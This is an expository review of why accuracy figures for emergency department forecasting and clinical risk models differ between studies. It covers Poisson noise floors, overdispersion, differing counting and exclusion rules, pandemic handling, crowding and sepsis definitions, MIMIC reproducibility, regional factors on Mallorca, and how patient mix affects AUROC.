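A count is overdispersed when its variance is higher than its mean. If the variance is D times the mean, the noise floor rises by a factor of √D. With D = 1.5, the MAPE floor for an ED with 100 arrivals a day rises from 8.0% to 9.8%.

Published values of D vary a lot, mostly because researchers remove different amounts of predictable variation before calculating it. In *Forecasting arrivals and occupancy levels in an emergency department*, Whitt and Zhang (2019) studied Rambam again, using 200 weeks of data that excluded the 2006 Lebanon war. Before they removed any predictable variation, D was 4.24. Some of that variation came from predictable differences between weekdays, since Sundays averaged 164 arrivals and Saturdays 107. Within a single weekday, D was only 1.6 to 2.2.

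| ED | Average count | Variance / mean | Variation removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambam, 200 weeks | 134.7 a day | 4.24 | None |
| Rambam, 200 weeks | 107–164 a day | 1.60–2.17 | Weekday |
| Rambam, 25 weeks | 133.8 a day | 1.51 | Weekday |
| Rambam, 25 weeks | 133.8 a day | 1.21 | Weekday and the level of each week |
| Santiago de Compostela, 2015–2019 | 419 a day | 4.81 | None |
| Large UK ED, 2014–2019 | 15.1 an hour | 5.17 | None |
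| Perth Children's Hospital, by quarter | 128–212 a day | 1.6–6.7 | Differences between quarters |

The Santiago figures come from Reboredo and colleagues and the UK ones from *Softplus and Neural Architectures for Enhanced Negative Binomial INGARCH Modeling* (2025). Both are too high to be good estimates of the true floor because they include predictable patterns, such as busy Mondays in Santiago and quiet nights in the UK. The value of 1.21 is too low because it assumes that the forecaster knows whether each week will be busy, which Whitt and Zhang point out is usually not the case. A value of about 1.5 to 2 seems a reasonable guess for daily arrivals at an ED like Rambam's.

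It would be a bad guess for some other EDs. The Perth data come from *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* by Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026). Always forecasting the quarter's average would have missed by roughly 7.5% from April to June 2021 and by about 14% in the next three months. The number of children admitted from the ED, which Williams and colleagues were predicting, was much closer to Poisson, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.64. Even when they retrained their model every week, its average daily error was higher in quarters when ED arrivals were more overdispersed (a correlation of 0.68). So even at one hospital, with one model, an accuracy figure depends on how erratic the test months were.

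#### What the floor does to comparisons between methods

Noise also makes methods look more alike than they are. Whitt and Zhang (2019) used six methods to forecast daily arrivals one day ahead and tested them all on the same 443 days. A model that used only the weekday had a mean squared error of 264.6, and a small neural network had 265.8. The best method, a seasonal ARIMA model with holidays and temperature (SARIMAX), had 191.8. Its RMSE was 13.8 patients, 15% lower than the weekday model's 16.3.

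Poisson noise would contribute about 135 to the squared error of every method. Subtracting it leaves about 130 for the weekday model and 57 for SARIMAX, so SARIMAX removed more than half of the weekday model's removable error, though using actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts gave it some advantage. Its MAPE was 8.4%, and Poisson noise alone would produce 6.9%. Even an excellent method could hardly get below 7% at this ED, whereas a much weaker one could do so at an ED with 400 arrivals a day.

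The weekday result is also evidence against Silva's suggestion that calendar variables improve forecasts only above around 400 visits a day. Rambam had a third as many visits, and knowing the weekday alone removed more than half of the variance.

#### Size stops helping eventually

If Poisson noise were the only source of error, forecasts for a whole country would be almost perfect. Lino, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting*, tested this kind of aggregation on 81 Portuguese hospitals. They trained one neural network to forecast daily visits over the next 28 days for each hospital, for five regions and for the whole country. They report the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the sum of all the misses divided by the sum of all the actual counts. Dividing the MAE by the WAPE gives the average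 daily count, and from that the floor:

| Level | Average visits a day | MAE | WAPE | Poisson floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 204 | 22.0 | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Region | 3,300 | 162.8 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Country | 16,500 | 897.8 | 5.4% | 0.6% |

The hospital forecasts have the lowest MAE of the three but the highest WAPE. The national forecasts have the highest MAE, but their WAPE is close to that of the regional forecasts, although the country has five times as many visits as the average region.

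The hospital error is about twice its Poisson floor, while the national error is almost nine times its floor. Random variation at separate hospitals tends to cancel out when their counts are added together, but changes that affect every hospital in the same way do not. A flu wave that raised demand by 5% everywhere would add 825 visits a day nationally, where the Poisson standard deviation is only 128. The 28-day horizon and a test period that ran from December to April probably made such shared changes harder to predict. The Poisson floor is therefore far too low to be a useful target for national or regional forecasts. It is most informative for single hospitals, especially small ones.

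### Errors below the floor

Real arrivals usually vary more than Poisson counts, so an error below the floor is a reason to look more closely at how a study got it. An error can fall below the floor by chance if the test is short. With Poisson arrivals, the standard error of the average miss is about 0.76/√n of its expected value, where n is the number of test days. That is 13% for 35 days and 4% for a year. Joondalup's MAPE of 4.61% was slightly below its floor of 4.9%, but it came from 35 days and was the lowest of six methods. Over 225 days, the lowest error there was 4.98%.

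Luck is a much less convincing explanation for the study by Jilani and colleagues, which Silva singles out as very promising. They fitted a separate model to each weekday at four EDs:

| Visits a day | MAPE | Poisson floor |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 3.19% | 5.5% |
| 177 | 3.35% | 6.0% |
| 92 | 4.14% | 8.3% |
| 64 | 3.95% | 10.0% |

All four errors in Silva are far below the floor, and the gap is widest at the smallest ED. Even in a test of only 28 days, an error 60% below the floor would be more than four standard errors from what a perfect forecaster should expect. This casts doubt on Silva's interpretation of the similar errors at large and small EDs as a sign that the method works well regardless of size.

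The arrivals may have been more regular than Poisson. This happens when patients have appointments, because booking systems are meant to make arrivals predictable, as *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* notes. Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) describe a clinic at a South Korean teaching hospital where the variance was about half the mean. But the smallest of the four EDs takes patients without appointments, and its variance would have to be less than a sixth of the mean to explain the result. It seems more likely that there was leakage, or that somebody had smoothed or averaged the test counts beforehand. The error alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a hospital shouldn't expect to repeat the result until someone has checked.

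Another result in the review has a similar problem. Calegari and colleagues got a MAPE of 2.91% one day ahead and 10.67% seven days ahead at a small Brazilian ED. Silva gives the ED's volume as 48 visits a day in one place and 68 in another, so the floor is 11.5% or 9.7%. A forecaster who knew λ would have the same floor at every horizon, so the one-day error looks oddly low, though Silva attributes the difference to the longer horizon. If the one-day error came from a single test day, a value that low would occur by chance about one time in six.

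## Do two hospitals' records measure the same thing?

Two emergency departments can treat the same people and still record different numbers of arrivals. Each hospital or research team decides what counts as an arrival, which patients to include and which records to delete. They make these decisions before fitting any model, and their choices change both the average count and how hard the counts are to forecast.

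### When does a patient arrive?

A patient comes into the emergency department, registers at a desk and sees a triage nurse, who judges how urgent the case is. When the department is busy, there can be long gaps between these steps. Australian hospitals take the arrival time from the first recorded contact with staff, whether registration or triage, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Emergency department stay—presentation time, hhmm*. In England, NHS England's *Supplementary ECDS Analysis Technical Specification* (2025) defines the arrival time as when staff register the patient on the department's computer system, which should happen as soon as possible after the patient comes in.

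NHS England and NHS Improvement's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020) also sets a rule for ambulance arrivals in England. (A&E, short for accident and emergency, is the British name for an ED.) The patient's arrival time is when the crew hands them over or 15 minutes after the ambulance pulls up, whichever is earlier. If an ambulance pulls up at 9:50 and the crew can't hand over until 10:40, the arrival time is 10:05. A hospital that registered the patient in the ambulance at 9:50 would count the same arrival in the previous hour. This difference hardly matters for daily counts, but it adds error to hourly ones.

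Hospitals' records can also assign visits to different dates. NHS England counts each visit on the day the patient leaves. That makes little difference to a monthly total, which is what the rule is for. But if a team built daily counts this way, everyone who arrived after noon and stayed for 12 hours would count towards the next day, and the team would be forecasting departures rather than arrivals. Stays that long made up 10% of visits to England's major A&E departments in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Huang and colleagues, by contrast, counted registered visits per calendar day in Tampa.

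The count also depends on which other services are on the site. In England, when staff send a patient from the main ED to an urgent treatment centre next door, the visit is included only in the centre's count. If they send the patient straight to a same-day emergency care unit, the visit doesn't count as an A&E attendance at all. An ED that opens such a unit can therefore record a fall in demand even though just as many people arrive.

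### Which patients count?

Pregnant women who come to an English early pregnancy unit without an appointment don't count as A&E attendances, and neither do patients at sexual health clinics. At a hospital without a separate early pregnancy unit, some of these women would presumably go to A&E and appear in its figures. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, Australian states could choose between two specifications for the national data, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Emergency department care 2022–23*. Only one counted people who came just to do the paperwork for a planned admission and people who were waiting for transport and received no care.

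Researchers then add their own exclusions. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), a study of triage at a children's ED, excluded visits that were mainly for mental health and patients so ill that they bypassed normal triage. It counted anyone up to the age of 21 as a child. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) included only adults aged 18 and over, so patients aged 18 to 21 would qualify for both datasets. It excluded direct psychiatric admissions, women who went straight from the ED to the labour ward, and stays of less than an hour. The one-hour rule alone removed 8,995 of 207,489 hospital visits, or 4.3%. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Jones, Walker and colleagues, 2026), which forecast waiting-room numbers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, excluded no patients.

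Even a rule as simple as "exclude mental health visits" needs a list of codes. NHS England's list includes self-harm and hallucinations, but also dementia and delirium. A team that used it would exclude many confused elderly patients whom a team with a narrower list would keep.

People who leave the ED before anyone treats them still take up space in the waiting room, but a hospital that counts only treated patients will miss them. English hospitals count them and record their departure as the time when staff notice they have gone. Their recorded length of stay therefore depends partly on how often staff check the waiting room.

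This invented example shows how two exclusion rules affect the forecast error at one ED. Each cell gives last week's count, used as the seasonal naive forecast, followed by this week's count.

| Day | Everyone who registers | Without people who leave unseen | Without people who leave unseen or children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 112, 133 | 104, 119 | 82, 94 |
| Tuesday | 115, 108 | 108, 102 | 88, 80 |
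| Wednesday | 102, 113 | 96, 105 | 76, 83 |
| Thursday | 112, 99 | 105, 95 | 84, 75 |
| Friday | 104, 122 | 97, 110 | 77, 88 |
| Saturday | 103, 93 | 97, 89 | 77, 68 |
| Sunday | 91, 102 | 85, 94 | 65, 72 |
| **Average this week** | 110 | 102 | 80 |
| **MAE** | 13.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| **MAE / average** | 11.8% | 9.8% | 11.3% |

Leaving out the people who gave up waiting cuts the MAE by almost a quarter. More people give up on busy days, so removing them makes those days look less extreme. Leaving out children as well lowers the MAE again but raises the percentage error, because the remaining count is smaller. The manager would still have to find staff for the children. The forecasting method and the arriving patients are the same in all three columns, but a paper reporting an MAE of 9.0 would seem to have a much better method than one reporting 13.0.

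### Impossible stays and missing entries

Hospital records often contain events that can't have happened. Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues describe their data cleaning in unusual detail in *Deep Learning-Based Forecasting of Boarding Patient Counts to Address ED Overcrowding* (2025). Their data cover 308,196 visits to an ED in Alabama between January 2019 and July 2023. They removed 51 visits where the patient had apparently spent more than seven months in a treatment room, and 74 where the patient had waited over 300 hours for a bed. Most of these had identical departure times, which suggests a logging error.

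They also removed every visit with more than nine hours in the waiting room, or 2.1% of the data. The computer recorded about 90% of those waits as lasting months, so they were clearly errors. The other roughly 650 visits may have been real. If so, they probably happened when the ED was very crowded, which is when a forecast would be most useful. The same limit would be riskier in England, where many visits last 12 hours or more, although that time includes treatment as well as waiting.

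Studies and hospitals also handle missing entries differently. About 2% of the Alabama visits had no triage level, and the team gave them all level 3, the most common. Jones and colleagues entered a zero for any hour with no recorded arrivals or no recorded patients waiting. The zero is correct if there were none, but if a computer failure caused the gap, the model would learn from a false zero. NHS England drops records with missing or negative departure times when it calculates how long patients stay. In Tampa, Huang and colleagues found no missing dates and removed no outliers, so their error includes every unusual day in the record.

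### With or without the pandemic

ED visits fell sharply in early 2020, and research teams have dealt with this in very different ways:

| Study | Data | Treatment of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, daily visits | 2017–2025 | Kept in full |
| Balearic Islands, visits per shift | Up to 2022 | Cut from March 2020 to December 2021 |
| Boston area, daily arrivals | 2010–2019 | Data end before it |
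| Alabama, patients waiting for a bed | 2019–2023 | Cut from April to July 2020 |
| Alabama, patients in the waiting room | 2019–2023 | Cut from January 2020 to May 2021 |
| Mayo Clinic, patients in the waiting room | 2023–2025 | Data start after it |

Huang and colleagues kept the pandemic period in their data to see how accurate their models were during real shocks. The Boston-area study, *Weather information improves a predictive model of emergency department arrivals* (Burlotos, Stenson and colleagues, 2025), avoided the pandemic by using older data. Neither choice is wrong, but the Tampa models had a harder test. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) offers a useful compromise. Its main test year ends in February 2020, and a separate test on 2022 data shows whether a model trained before the pandemic still works after it.

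The two Alabama studies come from largely the same team and use the same hospital's records, but they exclude different amounts of data. The second, *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues, 2025), leaves out 17 months, while the first leaves out only a few. The first describes its excluded period as "April 2020 to July 2020", which doesn't make clear whether July is included. Its full date range contains 39,420 hours, and the team had data for 37,236. The difference is exactly 91 days, the length of April, May and June, so the exclusion apparently ended at the start of July.

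### What "crowding" means

Many papers forecast crowding rather than arrivals. The two are related, but *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* warns against treating them as the same, since crowding also depends on staff, beds and how long patients stay. An emergency department can be badly crowded even when few patients arrive, if the hospital's wards are full.

Researchers have no standard measure of crowding. Some use occupancy, as Nevanlinna and colleagues did in Finland. Others use waiting times, a score such as the National Emergency Department Overcrowding Score, or the number of boarding patients, who have been admitted but are still in the ED waiting for a bed. Vural and colleagues cite a review of 125 studies in which Mehrolhassani and colleagues found 109 different measures of how patients move through an ED.

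The Alabama hospital shows how much this choice can matter. The group there has published forecasts of three measures, all from the same years of data. The latest paper, by Vural, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Forecasting Prototype for Emergency Department Boarding Time*, covers the average time that boarding patients have waited. These are the best results six hours ahead:

| What the model forecasts | Average | MAE | MAE / average |
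|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the waiting room | 18.1 | 4.19 | 23% |
| Boarding patients | 28.7 | 2.10 | 7% |
| Average boarding time | 622 minutes | 94.2 minutes | 15% |

All three could appear in a review as "six-hour forecasts of ED crowding", with errors that differ by a factor of three. The best model was different each time, but some of the measures are also harder to forecast than others. Boarding lasts over ten hours on average, so many of the patients who will be boarding at 6 pm are already boarding at noon. The average time in the waiting room is about 87 minutes, so almost nobody who will be there at 6 pm has arrived by noon. Some of the boarding-count models may also have had a small unfair advantage, because they used a centred moving average, which includes data from just after the moment of the forecast.

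Studies differ even in how they count patients in the waiting room. Jones and colleagues counted the people there at the start of each hour, while Vural and colleagues counted everyone who was there at any point during the hour. If ten people are waiting at 2 pm and six more come in before 3 pm, the first method gives 10 and the second gives 16. The Mayo Clinic calls fewer than 15 waiting patients "green" and 15 to 30 "yellow", so the same hour would be green by one method and yellow by the other. The Alabama ED had about 7.8 visits an hour. If all those patients passed through the waiting room, its average of 18 waiting patients would be about 10 when counted at the start of each hour.

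Waiting times also depend on when the wait is measured from. England has long published the number of patients who wait 12 hours or more after a doctor decides to admit them, and now also publishes the number who spend 12 hours or more in the ED after arriving. In January 2026 the first count was 71,517 and the second was 192,168, according to NHS Providers, a ratio of 2.7. *12 Hour Performance Briefing 2022* (2022) reports a ratio of 21 for 2020–21. Because the ratio changes so much, multiplying by a constant cannot convert a forecast of one count into a forecast of the other.

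### Who has sepsis?

Patient-level models need a label for each patient, and for some illnesses the label depends on which definition is used. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. No single test confirms it, so researchers write rules that find likely cases in hospital records.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters. They ran a commercial sepsis model, which they had trained on their own patients, at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States for almost six months in 2024, without showing its scores to clinicians. They then scored the same predictions for the same 198,494 hospital visits against three definitions:

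- Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires a suspected infection and a worsening organ-failure score.
- SEP-1, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, requires organ damage and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever.
- The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ damage.

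| Definition | Cases | Share of visits | Median onset after arrival | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| ASE | 3,881 | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, averaged over different alert levels. It tends to be higher when the condition is more common. The model did best on SEP-1 by AUROC and best on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC, so which definition suits it best depends on the metric. Timing may explain part of the AUROC difference. When onset is later, the model has received more data by then, and the three AUROCs are in the same order as the onset times.

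Limiting the study to patients admitted to hospital from the ED would have changed the result even more. Among these patients, the same model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the ED, few of whom had sepsis.

Teams that agree on Sepsis-3 can still disagree about when it starts. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tried three readings that other researchers had used, on intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The number of cases ranged from 867 to 2,178. They trained three kinds of model on each version, including a Cox model, a standard method for predicting the time until an event. These are the AUROCs:

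| Model | Onset at organ failure | Onset at suspected infection | Onset at whichever came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The boosted trees were best in every column. But the Cox model, the worst of the three, scored higher with onset at suspected infection (0.844) than the boosted trees did with the earliest onset (0.829). If two teams had each published one of those results, readers comparing them would have wrongly picked the Cox model.

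Most of this difference came from an exclusion rule. The team left out patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, which removes more patients when onset is set earlier. When they applied the strictest version of the exclusion to all three readings, the LSTM still scored higher with onset at suspected infection than with the earliest onset, but the gap fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.2.

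Differences between published studies suggest the same thing, though less clearly because the hospitals also differ. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found higher AUROCs in studies that took their labels from diagnosis codes than in studies that used Sepsis-3. It attributes the lower AUROCs to a harder prediction task rather than worse models.

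### One database, different patients

Death in hospital should be much easier to define consistently. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* gives it as an example of an outcome whose definition, unlike that of sepsis, rarely changes between studies. If researchers also used the same database, their results ought to be comparable.

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested this with MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database that Cohen and colleagues later used. It contains more than 50,000 admissions and is open to outside researchers. Johnson and colleagues took 28 published studies that predicted death from MIMIC data, with 38 experiments between them, and tried to rebuild each group of patients from the description in the paper. In half of the experiments, their group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one.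 Some of the mismatches were much larger:

| Patients and outcome | Patients in the paper | Patients rebuilt | Died, in the paper | Died, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with enough clinical notes, death in hospital | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
| Acute kidney injury, death in hospital | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Adults with one hospital stay, death within 30 days of discharge | 31,244 | 29,572 | 3.7% | 16.4% |
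| First intensive care stay, death within 30 days of leaving it | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |

Johnson and colleagues consider the last group among their best reconstructions, because a PhD thesis describes it in full. The number of patients is close to the original study's, but the share who died is not. So a matching sample size doesn't prove that two teams studied the same patients or counted the same deaths.

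In the 30-day example, the original team had probably left out patients who died before discharge. The team may have thought this too obvious to mention, but it changes the death rate more than fourfold. Other papers didn't state the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, or how they handled patients who returned to intensive care. Even a rule such as "medical intensive care patients only" is ambiguous, because some patients stay in one unit while doctors from another service treat them. Only three of the 28 papers had public code that could settle such questions.

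Johnson and colleagues then trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, using the same inputs and no tuning. Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, matched or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and boosted trees did so in 82%. This suggests that many of the new methods added little, but the rebuilt groups may have been easier to predict, and some of the original papers predicted death only as a quick check on a model built for something else.

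The choice of patients and time window can affect AUROC far more than the choice of model. For predicting death in hospital, the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.79 among patients with sepsis, using data from the first 24 hours, and 0.98 in a group where the model could use data from the whole stay. The hospital, method and list of inputs were the same in both cases. By comparison, four of the experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 MIMIC patients, and their published AUROCs were all between 0.82 and 0.86.

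Johnson and colleagues did not contact the original teams, who could have cleared up some of the mismatches. They also rebuilt older studies from a newer version of MIMIC, with slightly different admission and discharge times. Neither point would help ordinary readers, who have only the paper.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2017 study since. *ACES* (2024), which presents software for defining patient groups in a reusable form, still relies on the 2017 result and attributes it to vague descriptions and missing code. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) lists patient selection and data cleaning among the problems that persist, even though researchers have had a shared library of MIMIC code since about 2018.

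## How do the region and the patients served change a model's accuracy?

Even if every hospital recorded its visits the same way, forecasts would be more accurate at some hospitals than at others. People fall ill at different times in different places, and they have different options when they need treatment. These differences affect how regular arrivals are and which inputs help predict them in demand forecasts. For patient-level risk models, the mix of patients can raise or lower the AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct.

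### What shapes demand in one place?

An input improves a model's forecasts only if it adds information the model doesn't already have. A weather forecast adds little in a region where every August is hot and every January is mild, because the date alone gives a good idea of the temperature. The date predicts temperature much less well in a region where snow can follow a week of mild weather.

Public holidays vary too, sometimes from one city to the next. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, a 2026 study of a hospital on Mallorca, includes local holidays such as 20 January and 1 March, which are ordinary days in most other places. It also mentions Oktoberfest, whose dates other researchers have used as an input for Munich. A model without these dates would probably make larger errors on those days, whatever method it used.

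Demand also depends on where else people can go. The Greek ED that opens only on odd-numbered days is an extreme case. On Mallorca, the population roughly doubles in summer, yet people from outside the Balearic Islands made only about 5% of the visits in the study, partly because they tend to use private hospitals. Where tourists go for care can change quickly. The study cites a 2023 newspaper headline about tourists filling emergency departments after they were no longer referred to private clinics. If the headline is right, demand at public hospitals rose for a reason unrelated to the number of tourists or how often they fall ill.

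Insurance rules can have the same effect. If an insurer starts charging people who go to an ED without phoning a doctor first, some people, mostly those with minor problems, will stay away. The ED will then see fewer patients on average, and a smaller share of them will have minor problems. A model trained before the change would forecast too many arrivals until someone retrained it, while a hospital in a country without such a rule would see no change.

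### Weather and tourists on Mallorca

The Mallorca study covers Son Espases in Palma, the largest public hospital in the Balearic Islands. The researchers forecast arrivals for the morning (8:00 to 15:00), afternoon (15:00 to 21:00) and night (21:00 to 8:00) staff shifts. Their data exclude children and gynaecology patients. They trained their models on arrivals from December 2015 to February 2018, used the next year to choose settings, and tested the models on arrivals from March 2019 to February 2020.

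Their main models use no recent arrival counts. The inputs are the date, the weekday, any holidays within two days, the number of residents, the number of tourists and the weather forecast published the day before. To find out what the weather and tourist data added, the team trained each model with and without them. They also tested a SARIMA model, which forecasts from the arrivals of the previous 365 days. These are some of the errors, as sMAPE:

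| Model and inputs | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all inputs | 9.21% | 10.02% | 11.73% |
| Random forest, no weather | 9.03% | 10.29% | 12.08% |
| Random forest, no tourists | 9.48% | 10.78% | 13.65% |
| Random forest, neither | 9.43% | 10.79% | 11.90% |
| Support vector machine, all inputs | 12.97% | 13.33% | 18.53% |
| Neural network, all inputs | 13.21% | 12.95% | 17.84% |
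| SARIMA, 1 day ahead | 7.69% | 9.14% | 10.48% |
| SARIMA, 28 days ahead | 8.52% | 10.48% | 13.58% |

Removing weather data made the random forest slightly more accurate in the morning and slightly less accurate in the afternoon and at night. The team checked whether such differences could be due to chance with the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasts' errors on the same days. They ran it on 1,000 random resamples of the test year and treated two models as equally accurate if at least 75% of the resamples showed no significant difference. The forests with and without weather data met this threshold for every shift, with no significant difference in at least 95% of resamples.

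Weather could still have a small effect. The team corrected for making 243 comparisons, so a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0002, and a test that strict could easily miss a small benefit. But any benefit was at most about a third of a percentage point, which would hardly matter for staffing.

The evidence on tourists is less clear than the Mallorca study's abstract suggests. The abstract calls tourist data statistically significant for accuracy, and the text specifies the afternoon shift and patients aged 75 or over. But according to the appendix, forests that didn't use weather data were equally accurate with and without tourist data in every shift and age group. In the afternoon, for example, 89% of resamples showed no significant difference. Tourist data significantly improved afternoon accuracy only when the comparison involved a forest that also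 used weather data. The researchers consider the effect small, at fewer than two patients per shift, and point out that tourism is so seasonal that the date already captures most of it.

The neural network's errors don't reliably show which inputs matter. For patients aged 15 to 54, its error was 9.25% with all inputs and 65.67% without tourist data. Tourists are a small minority of the patients, so it seems much more likely that one training run failed than that the missing data caused the increase.

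#### Why did weather not help?

Many earlier studies found weather useful. Burlotos and colleagues, for example, reported that it improved their forecasts of daily arrivals in the Boston area. The Mallorca team think their result is probably due to the island's mild and seasonal weather, for which the calendar is already a good substitute.

This is plausible, but it can't be tested with data from one hospital. The studies also used different weather data. The Mallorca team used real weather forecasts, with rain and wind reduced to a scale from 0 to 4, while some other teams used the temperature measured on the day, which nobody knows in advance. Forecasting by shift also makes the counts smaller, so random variation hides more of any weather effect. A better test would be to run the same models with the same weather inputs in Palma and in Boston.

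The three shifts show again how much of an error can come from the size of the count. Dividing the no-weather forest's MAE by its sMAPE gives averages of roughly 160, 110 and 70 patients for the morning, afternoon and night. The Poisson noise floors for those averages are 6.3%, 7.6% and 9.5%. The night forecasts have the highest percentage error but are closest to their floor.

#### After the pandemic

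The researchers also tested the forests on 2022 without retraining them. For the version without weather, the error rose from 9.0% to 14.9% in the morning, from 10.3% to 15.8% in the afternoon and from 12.1% to 15.3% at night. In the morning, the average error grew from 15 patients to 24. According to the text, accuracy did not worsen at night, but the appendix shows that the night shift's error rose by about a quarter.

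The team attribute the rise to lasting changes in how people used the ED after the pandemic. Some of it may be due to the model's age. The newest training data were one to two years old in the main test and about four to five years old in the 2022 test. Arrivals had been growing steadily before the pandemic, and a random forest can't extend a trend, because it forecasts by averaging counts from its training data. The 2022 test had no fair SARIMA result for comparison, because the year before it fell in the pandemic.

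The same method, using the same inputs at the same hospital, had a morning error of 9% or 15%, depending on the year. Neither figure would be a reliable estimate of the method's error in Boston.

### Moving a demand model to another hospital

A team can move either a method or a fitted model to a new hospital. Moving a method means training it again on the new hospital's data. Moving a fitted model is a much harder test, because the team uses it unchanged, with whatever it learned at the first hospital.

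*Forecasting emergency department crowding* (2009) reports an early test of a forecasting tool at five institutions that had played no part in developing it. The tool forecast the number of patients waiting, the occupancy and the number boarding. The researchers estimated its parameters from each institution's own past data, so they tested whether the approach worked elsewhere, not whether a single set of parameters did.

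Researchers have also swapped trained crowding models between a large academic hospital and a rural one. The models predicted whether the number of patients with acute respiratory illness who had been boarding for more than four hours would be unusually high for that hospital. At the academic hospital, the model trained there had an AUROC of 0.78, while the model from the rural hospital had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Both models were tested at the same hospital, so the difference can't be explained by one hospital's cases being harder to predict.

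The rural model may have been weak to begin with, though, since a model trained and tested at the rural hospital before the pandemic had an AUROC of just 0.54. Changing the period mattered much less than changing the hospital. At the academic hospital, a model trained before the pandemic had an AUROC of 0.82 during it, at least as good as the 0.78 of a model trained on pandemic data. On Mallorca, by contrast, old models did badly in 2022, though the outcomes and periods were different.

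Results can differ widely even between hospitals in the same health system. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* forecasts the number of boarding patients at two UC San Diego Health EDs up to four days ahead, using past boarding, scheduled surgery and the number of patients in the hospital. Compared with a two-week moving average, the best method cut the RMSE by 16–42% at the La Jolla ED and by 5–19% at the Hillcrest ED. Both EDs have the same climate and public holidays, so these can't explain the difference. Boarding at Hillcrest may be more erratic, or the moving average may already be a good forecast there. In either case, a paper that covered only La Jolla would have made the method look much more useful.

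### Why a correct risk model scores differently on different patients

The AUROC is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly. For a model that predicts sepsis, it is easy to rank a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle below an 80-year-old with a fever and low blood pressure, but much harder to rank two feverish 80-year-olds. A hospital that treats many kinds of patients gives the model more easy pairs, which raises its AUROC.

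We can estimate the size of this effect with a short calculation. Let p be a patient's true risk and x the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose that among patients who don't have the event, x follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose also that the model predicts every patient's true risk exactly.

Among patients with log-odds x, there are eˣ patients who have the event for each one who doesn't. To get the distribution of x among patients who have the event, multiply the normal curve by eˣ:

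eˣ × exp[−(x − m)² / (2s²)]

Completing the square shows that this is another normal curve, with the same standard deviation s but a mean of m + s². Now pick one random patient with the event and one without. The difference between their log-odds has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The model ranks the pair correctly when the difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

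where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows what this means for a group of event-free patients with a median risk of 5%.

| s | Risk of the middle two thirds of event-free patients | AUROC of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% to 8% | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 2% to 13% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 1% to 19% | 0.86 |

A model's AUROC can fall when it is used at another hospital, even if the model can't be improved without new information about the patients. If the patients have a spread of 1.5 at the first hospital and 1.0 at the second, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.76, although every prediction is still correct.

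The mean m no longer appears in the formula, so under these assumptions a higher event rate at a hospital does not by itself change the AUROC if the spread stays the same. In practice, the event rate and the spread often change together. A specialist hospital may have both more sepsis and fewer patients who are obviously fine. Dutta and colleagues' sepsis model fits this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for admitted patients.

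### How to tell a change in patients from a failing model

An AUROC can also fall because the model is wrong about the new patients. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* gives the standard terms for two kinds of change over time, which also apply to differences between hospitals. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example because the patients are older. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, so that patients with the same inputs have a different risk.

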